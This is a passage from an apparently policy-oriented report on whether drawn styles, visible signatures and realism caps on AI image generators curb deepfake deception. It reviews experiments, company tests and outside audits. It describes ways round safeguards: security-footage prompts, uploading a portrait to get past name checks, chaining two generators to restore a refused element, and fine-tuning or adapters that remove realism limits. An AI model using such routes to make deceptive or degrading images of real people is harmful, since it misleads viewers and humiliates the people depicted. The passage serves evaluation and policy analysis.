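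*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.76 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second (effects converted to d). In the second experiment, even the warned groups gave guilt ratings about one standard deviation or more above those of a group that saw no video.

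Some of that remaining influence may be reasonable. The warning described the content only as "likely to be false", and the group without a video had never heard anyone accuse the politician. The story also offered no other suspect, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because rejecting it left a gap in the story.

Their first experiment also offers some evidence about doubts that people form for themselves, which a signature would have to rely on. Among people who received no warning and heard the witness speak with a British accent, those who thought the video looked more fake gave lower guilt ratings. But the correlation was only −0.24, so their doubts accounted for about 6% of the variation in guilt ratings. With an Indian accent, the correlation was even weaker and not statistically significant.

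A visible signature might still persuade people more effectively than a written warning. When Clark and Lewandowsky asked warned participants why they thought the deepfake was fake, 62% to 80% of those who had recognised it mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, while only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. People may trust what they see more than a warning, although they may have looked for defects because of the warning.

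A recognisable style could also make people doubt genuine photographs that resemble it. In the second experiment, telling people that a genuine video was a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29.

These results allow a rough estimate. If seven in ten viewers realised that a picture wasn't a photograph, and realising this removed 29% to 63% of its influence on them, the style would reduce the picture's total influence by about 20% to 44%. The figures come from different kinds of images and different questions, so the true reduction could easily fall outside that range.

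There is less evidence about sharing. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which labelling content as AI-generated made people believe it less but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it. People share pictures for many reasons besides believing them, such as finding them funny, and a signature wouldn't remove those reasons.

### Harm that needs no false belief

A generated sexual image of a colleague can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The people passing it around may only want to mock or frighten her. Opponents of a politician can likewise share a degrading picture of them as a joke. Eliot Higgins's pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread even though he had been open about making them.

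Direct evidence is lacking on whether a visible style reduces this kind of harm. The closest evidence comes from Bünzli and Eppler's third experiment, in which recognising a realistic disaster picture as generated did not weaken its emotional effect. Compared with text alone, the picture raised negative emotions by 1.07 points among people who took it for a photograph, by 1.10 among those who suspected AI or were unsure, and by 1.11 among those who saw a label saying AI had created it.

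The schematic pictures in the earlier experiments had a weaker emotional effect, which suggests that a drawn style might make a cruel picture less upsetting, while a signature on an otherwise lifelike picture might not. But floods are very different from sexual images, and a caricature can also be cruel.

A picture can backfire on the person who uses it if viewers recognise it as AI-generated. In Bünzli and Eppler's study, people who suspected AI or saw the label trusted the sender about 0.6 points less. Those who suspected AI were also less willing to make sacrifices (4.3) than those who read only the text (4.8). People who already distrusted climate campaigns may have been more likely to suspect AI, which weakens the comparison. The randomly assigned label had a smaller effect on willingness, which wasn't statistically significant. Unlike a campaign group, an anonymous account posting humiliating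 pictures has no reputation to protect.

Supporters of a style limit can fairly reply that a measure against deception should be judged by how much deception it prevents. Apple's executives defended their drawn styles as a way to avoid deepfakes and confusion, not to stop harassment, and other rules can forbid sexual or degrading pictures in any style. A limit that prevented half of all deception would be worth having even if it did nothing to reduce humiliation.

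The answer depends on what counts as deception. People who recognise that a picture is generated may still come away with a false belief about the world. Many of Nash's participants could see that the wedding picture was fake, but as a group they still overestimated the number of protesters. Deepfakes are dangerous because they create false beliefs about what happened, so a style limit should be judged on whether it prevents those beliefs as well as on whether people can identify the picture as generated.

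### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test a signature directly with existing methods. They would start with true and false claims about real but little-known events, so that participants have to judge what really happened rather than what happens in a fictional story. The false claims should be harmless, because some participants would believe them until the researchers told them the truth at the end of the study.

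Each claim would appear in one of four versions, assigned at random:

- with no picture
- with a photographic generated picture
- with the same picture carrying the signature
- with the same scene as a drawing

The test has to keep the scene the same and change only the style. The Kamali team did this with ControlNet, a tool that fixes a figure's pose while other features vary, and made one scene look like a 3D render, a photo shoot and a phone snapshot. But they compared accuracy by generator, scene and type of flaw, not by style. Researchers could use an adapter to test the signature at several strengths. They should also pair some of the true claims with genuine photographs, to see whether the signature makes people doubt those.

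Experiments on deception need to pair every kind of image with both true and false claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) did this with human-made and AI-generated images to test labels. If the AI-generated images had appeared only with false claims, participants could have answered correctly just by assuming that "AI" meant "false".

Participants should see the posts on their own phones, in a scrolling feed made up mostly of genuine photographs. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) used a feed of nine posts and asked participants which ones they thought involved AI, how credible the posts were and whether they would share them. In the new experiment, the question about AI should come last, because it would make people inspect the pictures. The feed should also record which posts people actually try to share.

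A week before seeing the feed, half of the participants would complete an apparently unrelated task that teaches them what the signature means. Comparing the two halves would show whether a signature works only once the public knows about it. Because the researchers would assign this knowledge at random, the study would also avoid the problem with Bünzli and Eppler's comparison. Asking about the claims again a week after the feed would show whether people remember the claims but forget the style.

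The main result would be the share of the picture's influence that the signature removes:

R = (B_photo − B_signature) / (B_photo − B_none)

Here each B is the average belief in the false claims with that version of the post. Suppose belief on a scale from 0 to 100 is 52 with the photographic picture, 46 with the signature and 40 with no picture. R is then 6/12, so the signature removes half of the picture's influence. An R of 1 would mean that people believed the false claims no more than they would have without a picture. The researchers could calculate the same figure for the drawing and for sharing. R only makes sense if the photographic picture raises belief.

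The experiment would need to be much larger than Nash's. It would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size Nash estimated, assuming separate groups and one answer per person. Nash had fewer than 200 per group across all three experiments combined. Using several claims per person would reduce the number needed, but testing the lesson and several strengths of signature would increase it.

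A company that hosts a generator could turn the signature on by default for a random half of its users and compare how often each group's pictures reached people who took them for photographs. The comparison would reflect how many users turn the signature off before they share anything, which a laboratory feed leaves out.

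## Do limits on realistic images of real people work?

Limits on realistic images of real people can work well when a company enforces them strictly and the user asks for a famous person by name. They are much weaker when the user uploads a photograph, and several companies have loosened them since 2024. In OpenAI's own tests in 2023, DALL·E 3 almost never produced a picture of a public figure. In an outside audit two years later, Google's newest generator produced a picture of the public figure in all nine requests that involved one.

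### Who is in the picture?

A realism cap for real people requires more checks than a general one. The system has to determine whether a picture shows an actual person, as well as how photographic it looks, and most companies' rules then depend on whether that person is famous or has consented.

Bariach and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over the use of people's likenesses and found that courts rely on viewers' judgement because there is no objective test of resemblance. In 2019, the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model who allegedly looked "strikingly similar" to her. The same year, Israel's Supreme Court considered a coffee advertisement with an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of Nespresso. It held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, since the advertisement was making fun of Nespresso. In another case, a man sued the rapper Cardi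 B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was hidden. Software that compares faces might flag both look-alikes, even though one was part of a parody, but it would miss the tattoos.

Fame is easier to check than consent, because a company can keep a list of famous people's names but can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. But when someone uploads a photo of a colleague, OpenAI has little evidence of consent besides the user's word.

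OpenAI went further with Sora, its video app. New users recorded themselves speaking and filmed themselves from several angles, then chose whether other people could put them in videos (Michigan Public, 2025). This process gives a company some evidence of consent, but the dead can't provide it, and users were soon making fake footage of Princess Diana and John F. Kennedy. After complaints, OpenAI let estates ask it to stop such depictions, according to Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*.

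Whether a limit works also depends on where the generator gets the face. Bariach and colleagues distinguish three cases. The model may have learned the person's face in training and can produce it from the name alone. Someone may have added the face later with an adapter. Or the user may supply a photograph, so the model needs no knowledge of the person. A list of forbidden names helps mainly in the first case.

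### DALL·E 3's tests

The DALL·E 3 system card of October 2023 describes two tests of a rule that OpenAI has since dropped. The results still show what a strict ban can achieve.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for images of public figures. With an early version of the system, 2.5% of the resulting images contained one. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier, and the rate fell to zero. The initial rate was already low, probably because ChatGPT was removing names from prompts before passing them to the image model. If each prompt produced one image, zero failures in 500 tries is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

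The other test was harder. OpenAI took 500 requests from its early users that it had found likely to produce public figures. The finished system responded as follows:

- 0.7% produced an image of a public figure.
- ChatGPT refused 33.8%.
- The image stage, including the output classifier, stopped 29.0%.
- The remaining 36.5% (100 − 0.7 − 33.8 − 29.0) produced images without a public figure.

Users would have received a picture for 37.2% of requests, and about one in 53 of those pictures would have shown a public figure. OpenAI counted the other pictures, from 36.5% of requests, as successes, though many of them probably showed a stranger instead of the person the user wanted.

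The ban covered artistic pictures too. When a prompt asked for a "masterful digital painting" of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, ChatGPT changed his name to "a professional basketball player". It also replaced Nelson Mandela's name in a request for "an artistic take" on him. These results therefore measure a ban on likenesses, which is stricter than a realism cap and probably easier to enforce. A system with a realism cap has to allow the painting of LeBron James but block a photorealistic image of him, so it can misjudge the style of an image as well as whose face it shows.

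### How the rules have changed

Midjourney blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that he asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands and got an error message. Midjourney's David Holz had told users that he didn't care much about political speech but also didn't want "to spend all of my time trying to police" it. Blocking the two names meant the company didn't have to judge individual pictures, but it also blocked harmless ones. The list was soon out of date because Biden left the race in July.

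In March 2025, OpenAI let GPT-4o make photorealistic pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Jang (2025) explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone the model could depict opt out.

An opt-out list relies on people to know that it exists and ask to be added. BGR complained that OpenAI hadn't announced its list before the launch. OpenAI also has to recognise a person's face to apply the opt-out to uploaded photographs, since these may not include a name.

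OpenAI kept a limit on realism for public figures who are minors, so its system also has to estimate age. In OpenAI's own test, its classifier for uploaded images identified 97% of photorealistic children. One in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else, such as a young-looking adult. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

OpenAI's 2026 generators still rely on policy checks. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), 685 of 3,112 images that the model made from deliberately difficult prompts broke the rules. The checks caught 658 of them, leaving 27, or 0.9% of the total. For version 2.5, released later that year, OpenAI reported that 0.35% to 0.71% of difficult political prompts produced a forbidden image that the checks missed, depending on the model. The rate was 1.5% to 1.6% in a category that includes fabricated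 pictures of real people, religious satire and attempts to trick the system, so the rate for real people alone could be higher or lower.

Google checked names more carefully than photographs. In 2025, Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* described asking Gemini for a picture of Trump. Gemini refused, saying it could not create images of recognisable people, but when the writer uploaded Trump's official portrait and asked it to "reimagine this person", it made a recognisable picture of him.

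The next day Gemini refused that request. It then accepted a request for "someone who looks similar to this person", and the result could still pass for the politician. Google may have fixed the exact wording, or Gemini may have just responded differently the second time. Either way, Gemini had an image of the president's face and didn't reliably refuse. Bariach and colleagues point out that a company might avoid detecting likenesses because doing so means processing biometric data.

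### What outside auditors found

By October 2025, Google had apparently relaxed the check on names as well. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reported that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, had asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Gemini, until recently one of the strictest, now made realistic images of Biden, Trump and Taylor Swift. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, allowed all 15 people, Meta AI refused only Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Sora showed nobody who hadn't opted in, although Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, had used more sophisticated methods to get deepfakes out of it within a day of its release.

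The worst result came two months later. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They asked for images to match 30 false claims that had recently spread online, and the generator produced a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt. One showed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, at an official podium, announcing a link between autism and Tylenol used during circumcisions.

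The generator also added a real person the prompt hadn't named. The prompt described an MSNBC broadcast, and the picture showed Nicolle Wallace, one of the channel's presenters. Checking prompts for names can't prevent this, as OpenAI had found with the early version of DALL·E 3.

The table compares these results with earlier and later audits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran the March 2024 test, and NewsGuard ran the August 2024 test. The last row comes from NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026).

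| Date | Generator | Request | How often it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Midjourney | Election disinformation | 65% |
| August 2024 | Grok | 20 false news claims | 80% |
| August 2024 | Midjourney | The same 20 claims | 45% |
| August 2024 | DALL·E | The same 20 claims | 10% |
| October 2025 | Grok | 15 public figures at a protest | 100% |
| October 2025 | Meta AI | The same 15 people | 93% |
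| October 2025 | ChatGPT | The same 15 people | About half |
| December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 false claims | 100% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's new generator | False claims about US election candidates | 80% |

The prompts differ too much for the rows to show a precise trend, but OpenAI's rise from 10% in 2024 to 80% in 2026 is consistent with the company's rule changes in between.

NewsGuard's 80% is probably so far from OpenAI's own figures of under 1% for political images because they measure different things. OpenAI counts pictures that break its policy, which allows a good deal of political imagery, while NewsGuard counts pictures that support a false claim. A company can therefore enforce its rules almost perfectly and still produce images that people can use to deceive others, if the rules allow those images.

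Rules about famous people also miss a lot of political deception. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four tools in 2024 and got election disinformation in 41% of attempts. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI, Microsoft AI tools generate misleading election images, researchers say*, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. The tools were more likely to produce disinformation when asked for images such as ballots in the rubbish, which needn't show anyone famous.

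The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute in New York, found the same gap in 2026. In the spring it asked six generators for fake election material, and all six produced some. The pictures included an invented person stuffing ballots into a drop box and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the tests in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

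Some of the apparent refusals were easy to get around. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how testers asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. The testers then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

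### Faces that viewers know

The little evidence there is suggests that people often miss the fakes that get past a company's checks, even when they know the face. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the result stated in its title, and its participants weren't looking at small phone screens, where fakes are presumably harder to spot.

Knowing about a person could still help viewers judge whether a scene is real. Someone who follows a politician closely may realise that she was abroad on the day of her supposed arrest. But viewers would have to doubt the picture first, and a familiar face may make them trust it more. The fake image of the Pope in a puffer jacket fooled many people who knew what he looked like.

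### Removing a person from the model

A developer can also try to make the model forget someone. OpenAI did this to everybody when it trained GLIDE (filtered) without pictures of people. A narrower method starts from a finished model and retrains it so that a particular name no longer leads to a particular face. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, the training reduces this loss:

L = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, c_name) − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c_generic)‖²

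Here c_name is the encoded prompt with the person's name in it, and c_generic is the same prompt with a phrase such as "a politician" in place of the name. ε_ref again comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Once the loss is close to zero, the model responds to the name as if it meant "a politician". ChatGPT did much the same for DALL·E 3 by rewriting prompts, but this change is in the model's weights, so people who run the model themselves can't simply leave it out.

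An image generator uses the same weights to draw many faces and interpret many names, so retraining it to respond differently to one name can distort its pictures of people with similar names or faces. Developers can reduce this damage by penalising changes to its pictures of a sample of other people during retraining, but the sample can't include everyone.

Users could still get a real person's face by describing it, as they could if names were deleted from captions. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop the model from drawing any face that resembles the person's, including the faces of other people who look similar.

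A filter on finished pictures has the same difficulty. Suppose it compares each face with a list of 10,000 famous people and makes a false match once in a million comparisons. About 1% of ordinary faces would then match somebody on the list (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000). The errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a woman who looks like Ariana Grande. She couldn't edit her own holiday photos, even though she can certainly consent to the use of her own face.

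Sometimes a model is unintentionally unable to reproduce a person's face. When the Tow Center asked Grok and Meta AI for images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, both produced inaccurate likenesses, probably because he had become famous too recently for the models to have learned his face. Such gaps won't protect people for much longer, because a generator that can find a photograph of someone online doesn't need to have learned their face. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can already search the web while it makes a picture, and Nano Banana Pro seems to have looked up the name of a restaurant chain's chief executive to make a fake post more convincing.

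### People no list protects

Most people aren't on any list of public figures. If a user types a private person's name, the model will usually draw a stranger, because its training didn't link that name to a face. The danger arises when users give the model photographs of the person or use an adapter trained on such photographs.

Companies have made it easier to create realistic images of real people. Apple demonstrated its photorealistic editing in June 2026. In a post on Apple's developer forum titled *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, jouzas then objected that anyone who found a photo of him online could now show him doing whatever they liked. He asked Apple to at least display a warning. The reply suggested sending his complaint through the product feedback page.

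Being well known offers little protection against tools that work from a photograph. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union for links to deepfake pornography. He found them for 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500). After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected. Members in countries with laws against deepfakes were no less likely to be affected. One official portrait is enough to make such an image, and people often use software on their own computers, where no company checks the request.

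Grok, a hosted service, did little better. In early 2026, xAI faced a public dispute over Grok's edits of real people's photographs, especially sexualised pictures of women. Press coverage had given the company warning in 2025, when Digital Camera World mentioned that Grok would remove a woman's clothing and CJR reported that it would make sexually explicit images.

xAI promised to improve. In June, months after the promise, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the pictures were still there. Antipov (2026), in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, wrote that journalists had found dozens of new violations in a couple of days.

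Dozens of violations don't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many attempts Grok refused. But the violations are hard to blame on the technology. OpenAI reported that only 0.5% to 1.0% of its difficult sexual prompts got a forbidden picture past the checks of version 2.5. xAI also ran Grok's image generator on its own service, so it could have checked both the uploads and the results. The victims were mostly famous women, whom a company can recognise far more easily than someone's neighbour.

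A realism cap could protect private people better than a list if it covered everyone. The system would turn any person in an uploaded photograph into a drawing without identifying them. It would only need to detect that the upload contained a photorealistic person, which OpenAI's 2025 classifier almost always did. Apple's drawn styles had this effect until 2026. The cap would also block people who want realistic edits of themselves, who are probably most of the users. The system would still need a rule against sexual images, because these can humiliate people in any style.

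### Satire and the drawn alternative

The main objection to these limits is that people have good reasons to depict politicians. OpenAI's reasons for allowing public figures in GPT-4o included satire, political speech, education and history. Jang argued that companies tend to undervalue everyday benefits such as humour because they weigh them against hypothetical worst cases.

Politicians now use the technology this way too. CJR described videos that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had posted of a "cartoonishly oafish" JD Vance, the vice-president. Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, made an advertisement in which a generated Cuomo washed skyscraper windows. A ban on likenesses would have stopped both the videos and the advertisement. Consequence raised a related fear that companies under political pressure might allow jokes about one party and not the other.

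Strict checks block some legitimate pictures. When outside specialists tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's automatic filters alone let through forbidden output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse, forbidden output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. These figures cover every kind of request, and the testers were trying to make the safeguards fail. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, wrongful refusals were below 1% with or without ChatGPT's own refusals. A satirist's requests are likely to resemble the testers' prompts more than ordinary ones.

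A drawn style makes those mistakes much less harmful. A satirist wrongly limited to a cartoon can still make the joke, whereas a wrongful refusal leaves them with no image at all. Political cartoonists have always worked in drawings, and BGR observed that everyone knows how to read a Studio Ghibli-style picture of Trump, unlike one that could pass for a photograph.

OpenAI seems to have tried this in 2026. In the Brennan Center's spring tests, ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud. By October, it consistently responded with cartoons. Ahmed gives the example of a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to make it but offered a copy marked as fictional, while a faster version removed the mark when asked. In October, the slower version refused and the faster one drew a cartoon of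 the memo, which would work for a joke about the department but not as a forgery.

This small test covered only one company's handling of one subject. The company doesn't seem to have handled candidates the same way, judging by the 80% NewsGuard reported the same month. But the test suggests that a company can enforce a drawn style for certain subjects without first identifying anyone in the picture.

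The drawn style also has drawbacks. Some satire, such as a parody of an official portrait or a staged handshake, needs a photographic look and is less effective as a cartoon. A drawing can also spread a false accusation. In Bünzli and Eppler's experiments, schematic disaster pictures persuaded people about as well as realistic ones. A cartoon of an official stuffing a ballot box still conveys the accusation that she did it, though viewers would at least know they were looking at someone's claim and not a photograph of the crime.

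## How easily do prompts and fine-tuning remove the limit?

A prompt can often override a default. Fine-tuning can remove almost any purely stylistic limit, but it requires access to the model's weights. In 2025, researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, trained an open-weight model for ten minutes and raised the share of its pictures that people rated excellent for realism from 8% to 39%. Ceilings on realism in hosted services are harder to remove because users can change only their prompts and uploads.

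| | Default | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Users can often get round it with a prompt | Prompts work only if they reach a photographic look that the ceiling misses |
| Open-weight model | A prompt or a small adapter removes it | Users can leave out any checks outside the model. Retraining a style can take minutes, but restoring missing knowledge takes much longer |

### What users can change with words

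Midjourney's founder thought in 2022 that getting away from its default style might take 100 hours. By 2024, Kamali and colleagues could make its pictures look more like photographs by adding just a few camera terms to the prompt, although traces of the style remained.

A default set by the prompt rewriter disappears when the user asks for a photograph, but a default in the weights is more persistent. In the Tencent paper, *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model whose pictures of people tend to look oily. They gave the original model 200 requests for photographs with words about realism added, and gave their fine-tuned version the same requests unchanged. The fine-tuned version did significantly better.

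Better wording can still make pictures more realistic. *RealGen* left the image model unchanged and trained a language model to rewrite prompts, rewarding it when detection software classified the resulting pictures as real. The rewriter learned to add detail to the scene and mention small imperfections, and the pictures became more realistic. A tool like this could weaken a default limit on photorealism for people who have no skill with prompts.

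On a hosted service, some of the default look may remain even with a careful prompt. *the rise of opinionated models* compares two pictures made from a long description of a caped figure at an office lift. The compositions were almost identical, but OpenAI's picture still looked shiny, while Krea's looked like a snapshot.

### Other ways to look like a photograph

OpenAI's 2023 tests exposed a gap in DALL·E 3's limits. Asking for grainy security footage made a fake picture more believable. OpenAI showed the picture beside the same scene in the style of an ordinary colour photograph. The testers also made realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones, especially when they asked for the security footage style. OpenAI didn't report how often the technique worked.

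The gap exists because photographs don't share a single look. A studio portrait is sharp and evenly lit, a phone picture taken at night is blurred, and a security camera may record only grey shapes. A camera recorded all of them, but that isn't a visible property. A classifier trained mainly on attractive photographs may learn to recognise sharpness and natural colour, and miss a picture that has neither.

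Suppose photographs come in 20 broad looks and a limit blocks 19 of them. If users chose looks at random, the limit would stop 95% of their attempts. But someone who wants to deceive people needs only one look that works, and can find it by trying all 20 in an afternoon.

Poor image quality also helps a fake because grain can hide the waxy skin and malformed hands that give generated pictures away, and because viewers expect security footage to look bad.

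A maker can largely avoid the problem by listing the styles it allows instead of those it forbids. Apple's menu of drawn styles worked this way until 2026, so a request for security footage would have produced a drawing no matter how the user described the camera.

Prompts also can't supply an ability the model lacks. Asking for a different style can make a badly lit scene believable, but it can't enable the model to draw an accurate birth certificate. OpenAI's testers found that DALL·E 3 had only a limited ability to produce convincing official documents, and that other software was still better for this.

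### Fine-tuning for realism

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove a style that a developer added for safety. The best evidence comes from researchers who wanted better pictures and treated the accidental "AI look" as a defect.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a reward model, which scores how well a picture matches a text. To cancel the model's biases, such as higher scores for red tones, the team compared each picture with two texts, one describing the quality they wanted and one describing a quality they didn't, and rewarded the difference:

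r = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

Here f(x) is the picture x converted into a list of numbers, and C₁ and C₂ are the wanted and unwanted descriptions converted in the same way. Suppose a picture scores 0.30 for the wanted quality and 0.27 for the unwanted one, so its reward is 0.03. If making the picture redder adds 0.02 to both scores, the reward is still 0.03, and training doesn't push the model towards red.

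The training took ten minutes on 32 GPUs, or 5.3 GPU-hours, and needed no new images. If each GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, the training would cost about $16, not counting the work of developing the method.

The evaluation used 500 prompts and involved ten trained annotators and three specialists, with five annotators judging each prompt. They rated 8.2% of the original model's pictures excellent for realism, and 38.9% of the fine-tuned version's. Four other training methods, all using the ordinary reward, scored between 5.3% and 8.3%, although one of them took 480 GPU-hours. The choice of reward therefore mattered far more than the amount of computing.

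Shen and colleagues also used the same method to move the model away from photorealism, towards comics and concept art, by changing the descriptions. A developer could use it to make a drawn style the default, but someone with the weights could probably reverse the change with similar effort.

Krea also tried to remove the AI look when it developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX. The model was released on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*). *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's essay about the model, reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen examples were enough for a strong improvement. Black Forest Labs said people liked the results about as much as those of its closed model FLUX1.1 pro, but it didn't give a separate rating for realism or the computing time. It had also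 supplied Krea with a base model suited to further training, help that an outsider trying to remove a safety limit wouldn't get.

RealGen trained an adapter for the public FLUX.1-dev model and rewarded it for fooling detection software. One detector checked for visible faults such as greasy skin, and another for patterns in the pixels. A third score measured whether the picture still matched the prompt. The reinforcement learning ran for about 230 steps on eight processors, but the paper doesn't give the training time in hours.

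To measure the improvement, the team showed GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a generated picture and a real photograph of a similar scene and asked which looked more realistic. A generator whose pictures looked exactly as realistic as photographs would win half the time. The team tested all three fine-tuned models in this way:

| Model | Training material | Computing | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
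| FLUX.1-dev | None added | None added | 12.6% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Under a million chosen examples | Not given | 37.6% |
| Shen and colleagues' version | No new images | 5.3 GPU-hours | 40.7% |
| RealGen | Mainly existing photographs | 8 processors, about 230 steps | 43.4% |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | The same | Not given separately | 50.2% |

GPT-5's choices may not match human judgement. In RealGen's tests, training FLUX.1-dev on a common preference score, HPSv2.1, raised the share of comparisons it won with GPT-5 as judge from 12.6% to 19.1%. Tencent's human annotators saw no real improvement from training on the same score, though the training methods differed. The human ratings are limited too, because a picture can be rated "excellent" without fooling anyone. Neither team reported d′, so it's unclear how many more viewers would take the new pictures for photographs.

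These results also concern a look that arose by accident. If a maker put a signature into every stage of training and tested that it survived, people would probably have to train for longer than ten minutes to remove it.

### Adapters for real faces

Adapters make it easy to remove a limit on realistic pictures of real people from an open-weight model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 downloadable models tagged "Celebrity" up to the end of 2024 on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Almost all the tagged models were for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and 80% were adapters.

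A second count gives a similar total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 232,164 items on Civitai from November 2022 to January 2025. About 94% were adapters, and about 15% of those, or roughly 33,000, were made to replicate particular people.

Making an adapter takes few pictures of the person it depicts. Many creators said they had used as few as 20, although some of the most popular models used about 200. One video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A private person with a public social media account could easily have 20 pictures online, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

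An adapter also needs very few numbers to reproduce a face. *Adapters as Data* (2026) uses a collection of 64,974 adapters, each of which reproduces the face of an invented person. The adapters have rank 1, the lowest possible, so each stores only 2,000 numbers for a layer of a million weights. They run on a version of Stable Diffusion that enthusiasts had already fine-tuned for photorealistic portraits.

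The supply of celebrity models grew faster once a better base model was available. Hawkins and colleagues saw a jump in uploads in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX, and almost 2,400 new models appeared that December. Of the 2,083 models of real people they labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a celebrity model, and one of them had uploaded 975. The sites that host these models can therefore restrict them in ways that the original developer can't. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. At the time, Civitai's rules didn't clearly forbid models of adults made without their consent.

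Adapters can also change a picture's style, and *Stylus* (2024) found that 13% of the 76,000 public adapters it examined, or about 10,000, did so. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) reports that an adapter can learn a style or a subject from as few as 10 to 20 images. That figure covers styles in general, and making every kind of scene look convincingly photographic would presumably take more images.

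### Why a style costs less to restore than knowledge

An image generator learns most of what it knows about the world long before it acquires its final look. Lee and colleagues first trained Krea 2 on billions of small images, which taught it basic structure and how words relate to pictures. They later searched their captions for about five million subjects from Wikipedia to check that the collection covered them. A middle stage was "typically the last point" at which they could add abilities such as rendering text. They refined the look only after that, first with a small, hand-picked set of images and then with preference training.

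Preference training may narrow an image generator's range of styles more than its developer intends. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes models that end up making every picture in one style or overexposing nearly all of them.

A simplified formula shows why a limit that comes only from this late training is easy to reverse. In the ideal case, training with a reward changes the probability of a picture x as follows:

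p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and after training, r is the reward, and β is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a generator that makes drawings by default produces a photographic picture 1% of the time, the odds of a photographic picture are 1 to 99. If the reward multiplies those odds by 1,000, they become 1,000 to 99, and 91% of the pictures are photographic. But if the model has never learned to make photographic pictures, p_old is practically zero, and multiplying it by 1,000 leaves it practically zero.

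Someone would then have to train the model on enough photographs to teach it what was missing. A face adapter can work with 20 pictures because the base model has already learned how faces look from different angles and in different light. OpenAI trained GLIDE (filtered) without pictures of people, so that model would first have to learn faces, bodies and clothing. There seems to be no published figure for how much training that would take. It should take less than training a model from scratch, since the network has already learned a lot about objects and light, but far more than 15 minutes.

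A company can also make its own style easier to avoid. Krea (2026) released versions of Krea 2 from before and after the final training stages, and recommends training adapters on the earlier one. This suits people who want to customise the model, but a company that wanted a safety style to last would have to keep the earlier version private.

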